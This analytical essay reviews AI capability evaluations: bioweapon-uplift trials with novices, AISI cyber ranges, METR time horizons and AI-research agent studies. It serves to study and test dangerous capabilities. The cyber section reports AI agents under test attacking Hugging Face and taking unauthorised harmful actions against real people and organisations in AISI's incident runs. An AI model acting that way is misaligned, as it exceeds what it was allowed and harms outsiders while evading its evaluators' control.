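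Strict marking probably accounts for part of this ratio. In three of the sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, people had to select every correct statement from a list. Someone guessing at random on a list of five statements would get the whole question right about 3% of the time, so 5.1% is not much better than guessing. Such a low starting score makes a high ratio easier to reach. Zhang and colleagues also measured how far each answer was from the correct one. The AI group came closer on all three sets, so strict marking does not explain all of the improvement.

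Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert score. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. On the fourth set, a test of molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices 25.3%. The novices had an advantage in time, with up to 90 minutes for each question compared with 15 to 30 minutes for the experts. The scores therefore fairly reflect what a patient amateur can do with AI, but they are poor evidence of whether that amateur is now as good as a virologist.

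Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on their own, the third condition that Vaccaro and colleagues had asked for. On the molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of the novices using it. On LAB-Bench, it scored 60.5%, compared with 42.2% for the novices. So the novices either never got the models' best answers or didn't trust them. The novices did better than AI alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of very hard questions, but a few participants had found some of those questions online.

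Long-Form Virology is the most relevant set to compare with laboratory work, because participants work through the design stages of making a virus. It is also the only set on which AI didn't help. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because they gave every participant the key paper, so nobody had to search for it. The result is weak evidence, since only about 15 people did the task and its instructions accidentally left out a required section. But if the explanation is right, much of the benefit on the other sets may have come from finding information quickly. People with only a search engine could find much of the same information if they had weeks to look.

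The models' safeguards don't seem to have hindered participants much. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty with the safeguards. They got this figure by having an AI system read the participants' notes, so it may include people who had difficulty but didn't mention it.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to work with AI and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Each person could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all.

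The AI group had the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. There were five tasks, which together resemble reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence:

- measuring very small volumes of liquid (pipetting);
- keeping human cells alive and dividing (cell culture);
- joining pieces of DNA into larger molecules (molecular cloning);
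- using cells to produce a harmless virus (virus production);
- measuring the amount of RNA in a sample.

Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as many times as they liked. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production.

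The paper gives percentages and ratios for the separate tasks, and the counts in this table follow from them.

| Task | With AI (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
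| RNA measurement | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though the one for cell culture was close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 40 of 64 without, a significant difference. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of all participants, because AI may have affected who kept attending and because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. The AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner on average.

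Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues later combined all five in a statistical model, an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 86% chance that AI helps at all. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, though no benefit is quite possible, and a fivefold benefit like the one on the Virology Capabilities Test is very unlikely.

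Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the final step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead can carry over to later steps.

The choice of pass mark mattered too. In virus production, ten people in each group passed an intermediate check, so that check alone showed no sign that AI helped. But 14 people with AI and nine without met the final standard. Hong and colleagues had lowered that standard to a fifth of its original level after the trial, because participants had received only small amounts of DNA. They did this before they knew who was in which group, so they couldn't have picked a level that favoured one side.

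A much smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), had hinted at a bigger benefit. It gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, all new to laboratory work, three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

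Only four people finished, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in favour of AI about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the later results hard to interpret. The paper reports three finishers in the internet group after two attempts, but its description of those attempts adds up to two.

Romero-Severson and colleagues presented this as a pilot, and their observations are more useful than the counts. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Using o1 seemed to fix this, but people then complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down.

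### Four completions against five

The main result of the Hong trial depends on the nine participants who completed the tasks. Two more completions in the AI group would have put that group ahead. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, also says that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and outside forecasters also expected far more completions than occurred. At those assumed rates, 150 participants would have been plenty. But with only five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, a rate more than two and a half times as high, for the planned statistical test to show a significant benefit.

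Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of completion, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance if AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%. The trial could therefore easily have missed a doubling, but would probably have caught the much larger effect that many people expected. It is not good evidence that AI made novices worse, even though the completion rate was lower with AI (5.2%) than without it (6.6%).

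Fourteen people with AI produced the virus, but only four of them completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the nine virus producers in the internet group. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so the other ten people with AI almost certainly failed at cloning. A model that was better only at helping with cloning could therefore have changed the main result a lot.

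The same people tended to succeed at several tasks. If success at each of the three core tasks had been independent of the others, multiplying the success rates would give about one person completing all three in the internet group and one or two in the AI group. The actual numbers were five and four. Some participants were better at this work, with or without AI. For example, people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture.

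Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, since otherwise AI has little room to help. But the Hong trial shows that if almost nobody completes the task with AI either, researchers learn very little from the completion rate unless they recruit far more people. Romero-Severson and colleagues offer a partial solution, splitting the task into segments that everyone attempts, including people who failed an earlier one. Hong and colleagues partly did this, for example by supplying the DNA for virus production so that people who had failed at cloning could still try it.

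### Why AI helped less in the laboratory

The difference between the two studies' results is smaller than it appears from their headline figures. Converting the written-task result from odds to accuracy gives an interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.3, which just overlaps with the laboratory interval of 0.74 to 2.62. High success rates without AI also limit how large a ratio can get. Because 55% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, the ratio for that task would have been only 1.8 even if everyone with AI had succeeded.

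Odds ratios don't have this ceiling, and they still show a gap between the studies. They range from about 0.8 to 1.8 for the five laboratory tasks, all well below 4.16. Low numbers probably exaggerate the difference but are unlikely to explain all of it.

Participants in both studies made poor use of AI. Novices in the written study often did worse than the models alone, and many couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. When people with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. In the laboratory, a wrong answer can waste days. About 40% of the AI group in the laboratory study never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with a dish of cells. The group's belief that AI was helping also fell between weeks two and eight.

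Hong and colleagues argue against this explanation by pointing out that people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. But the interval for the odds ratio is wide (0.71 to 2.73), so heavy use could have helped considerably. The comparison also measures how much people used AI, which is weak evidence of how well they used it.

**Physical skill** is the explanation that sceptics of AI biorisk would expect, and some evidence supports it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe in words.

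The results for individual tasks fit this explanation less well. Cell culture takes sterile technique and a trained eye, so biologists have traditionally learned it from a mentor. Yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet, and the evidence that AI helped is strongest for this task. Cloning went badly at least partly because participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right materials, and the models often suggested the wrong ones, a mistake in reasoning about sequences that better manual skill wouldn't have fixed.

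The score on a written troubleshooting test shows how well a model helps someone who knows what to ask, rather than a novice. The expert who writes the question has already noticed the problem, picked out the relevant details and described them in technical language. A novice in a laboratory has to do all of this before a chatbot can answer.

DNA assembly is the clearest example of the mismatch. On the fragment-design task in ABC-Bench, AI raised novices' scores from 16.7% to 77.8%. In the laboratory, where cloning also involves fitting pieces of DNA together, 16% of participants succeeded with AI and 18% without it. The two groups differed in background, since the ABC-Bench participants could program, but the written task also probably covers only part of what makes cloning hard.

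Time is another possible reason, though neither study tested it. People in the written study had between 90 minutes and 13 hours for each task, while people in the laboratory had eight weeks. AI may help people much more when they are in a hurry than when they have time to read, watch videos and try again.

Hong and colleagues can't separate these explanations, and more than one may be true. Even so, for the same generation of models, gains were large on written tests but small or uncertain in the laboratory, so it would be a mistake to treat an uplift ratio of 4 or 5 on a written test as the uplift for a real project. Written tests may still be useful, because one that greatly overstates the benefit could rank models in the right order. Checking that would take laboratory results for models of clearly different ability.

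### Novices or trained people

A trial with novices addresses only one kind of threat. In a post for METR, one of the trial's co-authors says that it directly tested whether novices could use AI to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. The co-author calls for researchers to start piloting trials with experts, including teams working on new designs.

The main argument for studying novices is that far more people lack laboratory training than have it, so AI that could replace that training would greatly increase the number of people able to attempt an attack. Novices are also easier to recruit, and researchers can give them standard tasks with a clear result.

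Trained people may matter more because they are closer to succeeding. They can already do the physical work, and they can make better use of AI than novices can. Chan and colleagues expect the same better use of AI even from people with basic university biology. Hong and colleagues think these advantages may explain why other researchers have reported that AI speeds up trained scientists' work, even though it did little for novices.

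The Hong trial partly tested the effect of university biology, since half of its participants came from biological fields. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI was more helpful to participants with more biology experience. But 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point experience scale, so the trial had few experienced participants to compare with the rest.

An uplift ratio isn't enough to determine whether AI adds more risk by helping novices or by helping trained biologists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI doubles a novice's chance of a successful attack from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, and a trained biologist's from 5% to 10%, so the ratio is 2 for both. If 1,000 novices tried, AI would add 0.01 successful attacks on average, compared with 0.05 if a single biologist tried. But if 10,000 novices tried for every biologist, AI would add more attacks by novices, 0.1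 on average. Laboratory trials can estimate the chances of success, but not how many people of each kind would try.

Trials with trained biologists would be harder to run. Most can already do cell culture, so the tasks in the Hong trial would leave them little room for improvement. Researchers would need harder tasks, which are more likely to be hazardous or to have no agreed standard of success. Active Site suggests PhD students as one group for future trials. Researchers could reasonably start by giving them harmless work outside their specialty.

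### Newer models, more time and a worse laboratory

The most obvious objection to the Hong trial is that its models are old. By METR's count, four new frontier models came out during the trial, and participants got GPT-5 only in the second half. More capable models might help most with cloning, where the 2025 models often got the DNA sequences wrong. Liu and colleagues have since reported that AI agents match human experts on ABC-Bench, which includes designing DNA fragments. This is a good reason not to assume that the 2025 result still holds, although the laboratory results show that strong benchmark performance doesn't guarantee that novices would succeed at cloning.

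Only new trials can settle this. METR's post recommends one about every six months, with written tests covering the models released in between. The Hong trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run. That cost is within the range for written tests, which the same post puts at $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. But this schedule works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after a worrying result, so it would do little good for a model whose weights anyone can download.

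Neither of the two laboratory studies used a model from 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, mentions laboratory trials in their early stages. Meanwhile, Reflection ran a small planning trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either Beam or another model, Kimi K3. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

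Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion, because everyone in it used one of the two models. Without a control group that had only the internet, a small difference between the models could mean that neither helped or that both helped about equally. Reflection also acknowledges that the sample was small, that one result was a significant outlier, and that the difference wasn't statistically significant.

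Eight weeks is also short compared with the time a determined attacker might take. More time would probably raise completion rates in both groups, but the effect on the gap between them is unclear. The AI group was ahead at almost every step, so the gap might have widened. On the other hand, AI may mostly save time. In cell culture, half of the AI group had succeeded after 31 days and half of the internet group after 45 days, and a difference like that matters less the longer people have. A longer trial with regular measurements would show which is right.

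Hong and colleagues also supplied a fully equipped laboratory, so the completion rates are probably higher than they would be in real conditions. The effect on uplift is harder to predict. AI might help an attacker choose cheap equipment or find a supplier, a benefit the trial would have missed. But the difficulty of obtaining materials and equipment might also stop most people, whether or not they have AI. The red button at Los Alamos is a minor reason to suspect that models may give worse advice about unusual or improvised equipment than about standard equipment.

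### The trial as a proxy

The laboratory trial is itself a proxy task. Active Site notes that the virus in the trial is generally considered easier to produce than influenza and can't reproduce on its own. Participants also worked on separate tasks with materials the researchers had checked, so a mistake in cloning didn't ruin their virus production. Completing all three core tasks is therefore easier than making a virus from start to finish, and much easier than doing it in secret.

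Participants' reasons to persist also differed from a real attacker's. They were paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, and they weren't allowed to study at home. METR's post says that nobody yet knows whether trials like this overstate or understate AI's real-world effect, and that policymakers should treat them as one source of evidence among several.

The trial still shows better than a written test whether AI helps people make things in a laboratory, because the researchers measured what people made. It is a much more limited check on written tests, because the two studies used similar models with different people and together provide roughly one data point about how written gains relate to laboratory gains.

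A trial that measured both written and laboratory performance would provide better evidence. Researchers would randomly assign novices and trained biologists to have no AI, an older model or a newer one, then give everyone the same written test and the same harmless laboratory work. If the newer model produced larger gains than the older one on both, that would be some evidence that the written test predicts laboratory uplift. If it produced larger gains only on the written test, developers would have good reason to stop treating higher scores on that test as a sign of greater danger.

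## Cyber attack and AI research: proxies checked against outcomes

Evaluators can come closer to checking test scores against real outcomes in cyber attack and AI research than in biology, where nobody can check a model's test score against a real attack. Companies discover break-ins and sometimes report them, and AI developers use their own models for research every day and record the results. These records are patchy, and their owners decide what to publish, but evaluators can use them to examine whether real outcomes broadly matched earlier test scores.

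### From puzzles to simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023. It first questioned models in chat, then gave them capture-the-flag challenges (the puzzles that the cyber safety case template relies on), and later built simulated company networks called cyber ranges. Models kept becoming too capable for the tests. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model succeeded at them 73% of the time.

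A capture-the-flag challenge tests particular skills in isolation, while a real attack links dozens of steps across several machines. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over fully, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

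Even 3 completions in 10 requires a model to be very reliable at each step. If p is its typical chance of passing a step once it gets there, then:

p³² = 0.3, so p ≈ 0.963

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, which requires a p of about 0.984. A gain of two percentage points per step is therefore enough to double the completion rate, but it would be hard to detect with a set of separate puzzles. Each version made only ten attempts, however, and if the two were equally good, the newer one would still finish at least this far ahead about 18% of the time by chance.

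A second range, "Cooling Tower", gives more reason to believe that the newer version was better. It simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview couldn't finish it in April, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office-computing parts of the range. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. An inability argument based on the April failure would have been out of date within weeks, even though the product's name hadn't changed.

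### What the ranges leave out

AISI's ranges lack active defenders and defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alert. The model also starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could get in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but that it was uncertain whether it could attack well-defended ones.

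The lack of defenders could matter a great deal. As an invented example, suppose defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps. They would fail to stop it only about 19% of the time, and the model's completion rate would fall from 30% to about 6%. A model that succeeds by noisily trying everything would be stopped more often than one that works quietly, but the two could score the same on an undefended range.

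The ranges can also understate what a model can do. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit. A well-funded attacker could use more. Nobody has measured whether the extra tokens would make up for the difficulty that defenders add, and the answer presumably varies by network. AISI is now building ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, partly because undefended ranges will soon no longer distinguish between the best models.

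### Incidents during tests

In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test reached systems that evaluators had not built for them. The best known case is the attack on Hugging Face by agents in an OpenAI evaluation, which involved about 700 agents according to METR's August review. AISI's April results had left open whether models could get into a real company's systems, and three months later another developer's agents did. AISI had also scored its cyber ranges by what one model achieved in one attempt, which may be a poor guide to what hundreds of agents can do together.

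AISI's *Incident Report* describes a later incident in AISI's own testing. In 10 of 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models, agents took unauthorised harmful actions against real people and organisations. The most serious attempts failed, in one case because a human reviewer refused to approve an agent's submission, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters, a setup that isn't available to the public.

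Nearly all of these actions came from Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Earlier results gave good reason to think it could carry out long technical attacks. Mythos Preview had already finished a 32-step range, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) described Mythos 5 as a modest improvement over it on cyber benchmarks. But the range results didn't show whether a model would use those abilities against outsiders or could deceive them. AISI said the behaviour was more extensive and severe than it had anticipated.

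Models from two developers can get similar scores on tests of ability and still differ a lot in how they use that ability. Epoch AI notes the sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Newer models from the same two developers behaved quite differently in the AISI incident. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol, judging by AISI's counts. This comparison is rough because some agents reused material that earlier agents had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. AISI had also misconfigured some runs, which made the challenge seem impossible without breaking the rules.

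A confirmed break-in shows that a system can break in, at least under the conditions at the time, but not how often it would succeed or whether it would succeed against a better defended target. The AISI incident mainly shows what the agents would try. It is weaker evidence of ability because the most serious attempts failed.

A lack of incidents is much harder to interpret. If an agent takes a harmful action in 1% of its runs, 100 runs will contain no such action about 37% of the time. If evaluators notice only half of these actions, they will see none in 100 runs about 61% of the time. Missed cases are a realistic worry because nobody had set up monitoring of AISI's evaluation as it ran. AISI's general security monitoring happened to flag unusual traffic, and AISI is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

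Outside tests, there are even more reasons why a capable model might leave no evidence of its abilities. Filters may block it, its users may not want to attack anyone, and competent attackers try to avoid detection. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. That is reassuring about recent events, but it is very little evidence of what the models could do with their filters off.

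### Task length as a measure of AI research

For AI research, the most widely cited proxy is METR's time horizon. METR gives models tasks, mostly software work that a program can mark, and measures or estimates how long skilled people take over each one. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR finds it by fitting a logistic curve, which one can write as:

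P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of 4-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean the model can do any task that takes a person two working days. AISI, which uses the same kind of measure for cyber tasks, points out that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard.

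METR and AISI are running out of long tasks. METR put Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and considers measurements beyond that unreliable with its current tasks. Only six of AISI's cyber tasks take a person eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, despite a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI calculates that METR's 80% horizon has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. That agreement shows that models are improving quickly at self-contained tasks with clear marking, but it is not independent evidence about other kinds of work.

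Developers cite tests like these as evidence that AI is getting closer to automating AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses METR's measure alongside CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. Anthropic calls reproducing research a prerequisite for original research, so passing the test doesn't show that a model does original research well.

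OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents succeeded at real research tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them. An AI system judged whether the agents had succeeded and sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed. OpenAI says that success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, doubts that AI's work on itself will soon cause a sudden leap in capability. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, one of his arguments is that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short chunks of the research process.

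The success rates are hard to interpret because researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose in January they hand over only easy tasks, and the agents succeed at 70%. By July the agents succeed at 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and researchers hand over equal numbers of each. The overall success rate is still 70%, although the agents have become much better. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this, since two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI reports that its researchers now delegate longer and higher-level work. It could measure improvement more clearly by giving each new model the same set of old research tasks.

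OpenAI's figures on human help are more useful for checking the time horizon. Over six months, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore completed fewer than half of all such tasks without help, even if they never failed outright. This would put the 50% horizon for unaided work at OpenAI below eight hours, perhaps well below, compared with at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks.

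In this comparison, METR's measure seems to overstate agents' ability to do research, but the two figures cover different models. OpenAI's figure covers its own agents over several months, including older ones, while Mythos Preview is a newer model from another company. Researchers may also have intervened in tasks that would have succeeded anyway. Part of the gap is probably real, because METR's tasks come with complete instructions, while a researcher's request often depends on things the agent hasn't been told.

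Some evidence also points the other way. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a METR report on Anthropic that attributes perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in the company's progress to AI. METR calls this figure a guess, and it rests on unpublished data and Anthropic's internal index of capability. Naam sees no sign that AI progress has accelerated. People can't check a proxy against this acceleration while they disagree about whether it has happened.

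### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by choosing the research questions themselves. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when tables of data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. The answers weren't online, so an agent couldn't look them up.

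Kirgis and colleagues gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments, internet access and, in the end, six days. The researchers who wrote the original papers then marked the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable papers, but they didn't help with the experiments.

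The research itself was poor. The agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to those of the original authors, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and claiming less.

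Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced many of the same failures. That agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, so underspending doesn't explain the results. It did better in one way, by finding a real dataset that had changed over time.

These results are more compatible with high scores on METR's tasks than they might seem, because those tasks measure running code and fixing errors, and the agents did both. Tests with automatic marking tend to leave out whether an experiment was worth running or whether a researcher should have started again, because a program can't easily judge either. The time horizon may therefore be a good proxy for research engineering but a bad one for choosing and judging research.

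The study has serious limitations, and Kirgis and colleagues discuss most of them. It covered two papers, and the reviewers knew they were marking an AI system's work. The reviewers were also coauthors of the study and had spent months on their own answers, and the study's core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Anthropic had deliberately limited the AI research abilities of its strongest model, Fable 5, so the team couldn't test that model properly. The study also had no human baseline. A good researcher who is new to the topic might not produce an acceptable NeurIPS paper in six days either, and a few such attempts would show how much of the failure was due to the deadline.

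Blind review would remove some of the bias, but it is a noisy measure of quality. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were rerun. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. Of three papers by the AI system AI Scientist-v2, one scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how many drafts came before the three papers.

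Kirgis and colleagues also accept that AI could speed up AI research without being able to do open-ended projects. OpenAI's agents now put in about three working days for every one its research staff put in, mostly on tasks that people set. The two rejected papers are important evidence if the target capability is replacing a researcher, but they matter much less if it is helping a company's researchers make faster progress, for which a measure of engineering may be the better proxy.

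### Writing the forecast down first

Proxies in these fields have led to both underestimates and overestimates of AI capabilities. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months (about 2.8 times growth a year). In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months (about 5.9 times a year), and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. In AI research, anyone who inferred from long time horizons that agents could do a week's original research would have overestimated Opus 4.8.

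To test a proxy, people have to say in advance what they expect it to predict, because either kind of error is easy to explain away afterwards. AISI says its curve is not a prediction, so the new models didn't strictly prove it wrong. Someone who trusts time horizons can likewise say the measure was only ever about software.

Kirgis and colleagues did some of this. Before sharing any results, they asked twelve coauthors to predict what the agents would do. One coauthor didn't answer an open-ended question about how the agents might fail, so some of the counts below are out of 11.

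| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| A 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance (median) | Both papers rejected |
| A 60% chance of minor findings that interest the original authors (median) | Both agents produced some |
| 10 of 12 expected shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | The agents took them |
| 9 of 11 expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix | The agents fixed all but one of the obstacles they met |
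| 7 of 11 expected selective or manipulated results | No sign of deception in the logs, though one reviewer suspected choices made after the fact |

The coauthors were too pessimistic about the engineering and roughly right about the shortcuts. Without a record, people might easily remember both results as obvious. The last row shows why forecasters should also agree beforehand on who will judge the outcome and by what standard.

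The Brier score is a common way to score forecasts. It is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The 30% forecast of acceptance scores 0.09 for each rejected paper, but two papers are far too few to judge the forecast. If each paper had a 30% chance of acceptance and the two results were independent, both would be rejected 49% of the time.

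Forecasts of more distant outcomes also often depend on the proxy, which makes them a poor check on it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. In early 2026 one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the group had switched to a newer version of METR's time horizon. If the horizon overstates progress towards that outcome, the forecast will too, and nobody will know until the date approaches. *Quickly, There's No Time* describes another round of revisions after METR's report on Anthropic, and argues that many forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier.

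Evaluators could test a proxy sooner by checking whether it improves forecasts of nearer outcomes. They could give one group of forecasters only a new model's release date and its score on a general reasoning test, and give a second group its capture-the-flag results as well. Both groups would estimate the model's chance of completing a defended cyber range that no model had yet attempted. If the second group had clearly better Brier scores over a dozen or more models, the capture-the-flag results would add predictive information that the release date and reasoning score lack. If the two groups did equally well, evaluators would have little reason to keep using those challenges as a warning of real attacks.

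## Setting the score that counts as dangerous

Even if a written test ranked AI models perfectly by how much they would help an attacker, a developer using it would still have to decide which score counts as dangerous. The cut-off might be the score of some group of people, a multiple of what people achieve without AI, or the result at which the estimated risk of an attack becomes too high.

### Comparing models with people

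In May 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on four parts of LAB-Bench, which comes with human scores. Anthropic set the threshold at human level or better on all four. Opus 4 matched or beat people on three parts but did much worse at reading figures, so it stayed below the threshold.

Requiring all four makes sense only if an attacker needs the model's help with all four. An attacker who can read a graph, for example, doesn't need the model to do it. Anthropic also gave the models no search or bioinformatics tools for this test, so the scores may understate how much the models could help a user who has those tools.

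The right comparison group depends on the threat. If the worry is that a model could give a novice the help of a trained scientist, evaluators need to compare its score with trained scientists' scores. Comparing it with the scores of novices who have internet access shows only whether the model could add anything to what they can already do. For a team that already includes trained scientists, evaluators need leading specialists' scores, because the team would otherwise have to recruit such specialists.

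Using a model that outscores experts on a test doesn't make someone an expert. People who write difficult tests tend to leave out what every expert knows, because those questions wouldn't distinguish one expert from another. The virologists who averaged about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test could do a lot of routine work that the test didn't cover and that a novice can't do. Novices with AI scored higher than the virologists, but in the laboratory trial, novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than novices without it.

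Sometimes no human score is available. SecureBio wrote a set of "creative biology" questions about the unusual knowledge needed to engineer harmless organisms, and its researchers guessed that experts would score about 10%. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, scored 41%. Anthropic therefore used Sonnet 3.7 as the reference point and treated a similar score as weak evidence that a new model was not much more capable. Opus 4 scored 45%.

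Anthropic acknowledged that gradual changes can cross an important threshold unnoticed, and said it did not treat this test as strong evidence of safety. For example, ten rises of four points each would take the score from 41% to 81% without any single comparison looking alarming.

The cut-off also depends on how evaluators count repeated attempts. Opus 4 averaged 45%, but scored 81% when Anthropic counted the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker couldn't tell which answer was right. That is reasonable when nobody can check the answers, but less so for advice that an attacker could test with a cheap experiment.

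### Multiplying the score people get without AI

Anthropic used an uplift ratio for its trials of acquisition planning. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources, while other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

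People using Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the control group. The ratio for Sonnet 4 was 1.7, which Vaccaro and colleagues list as not statistically significant.

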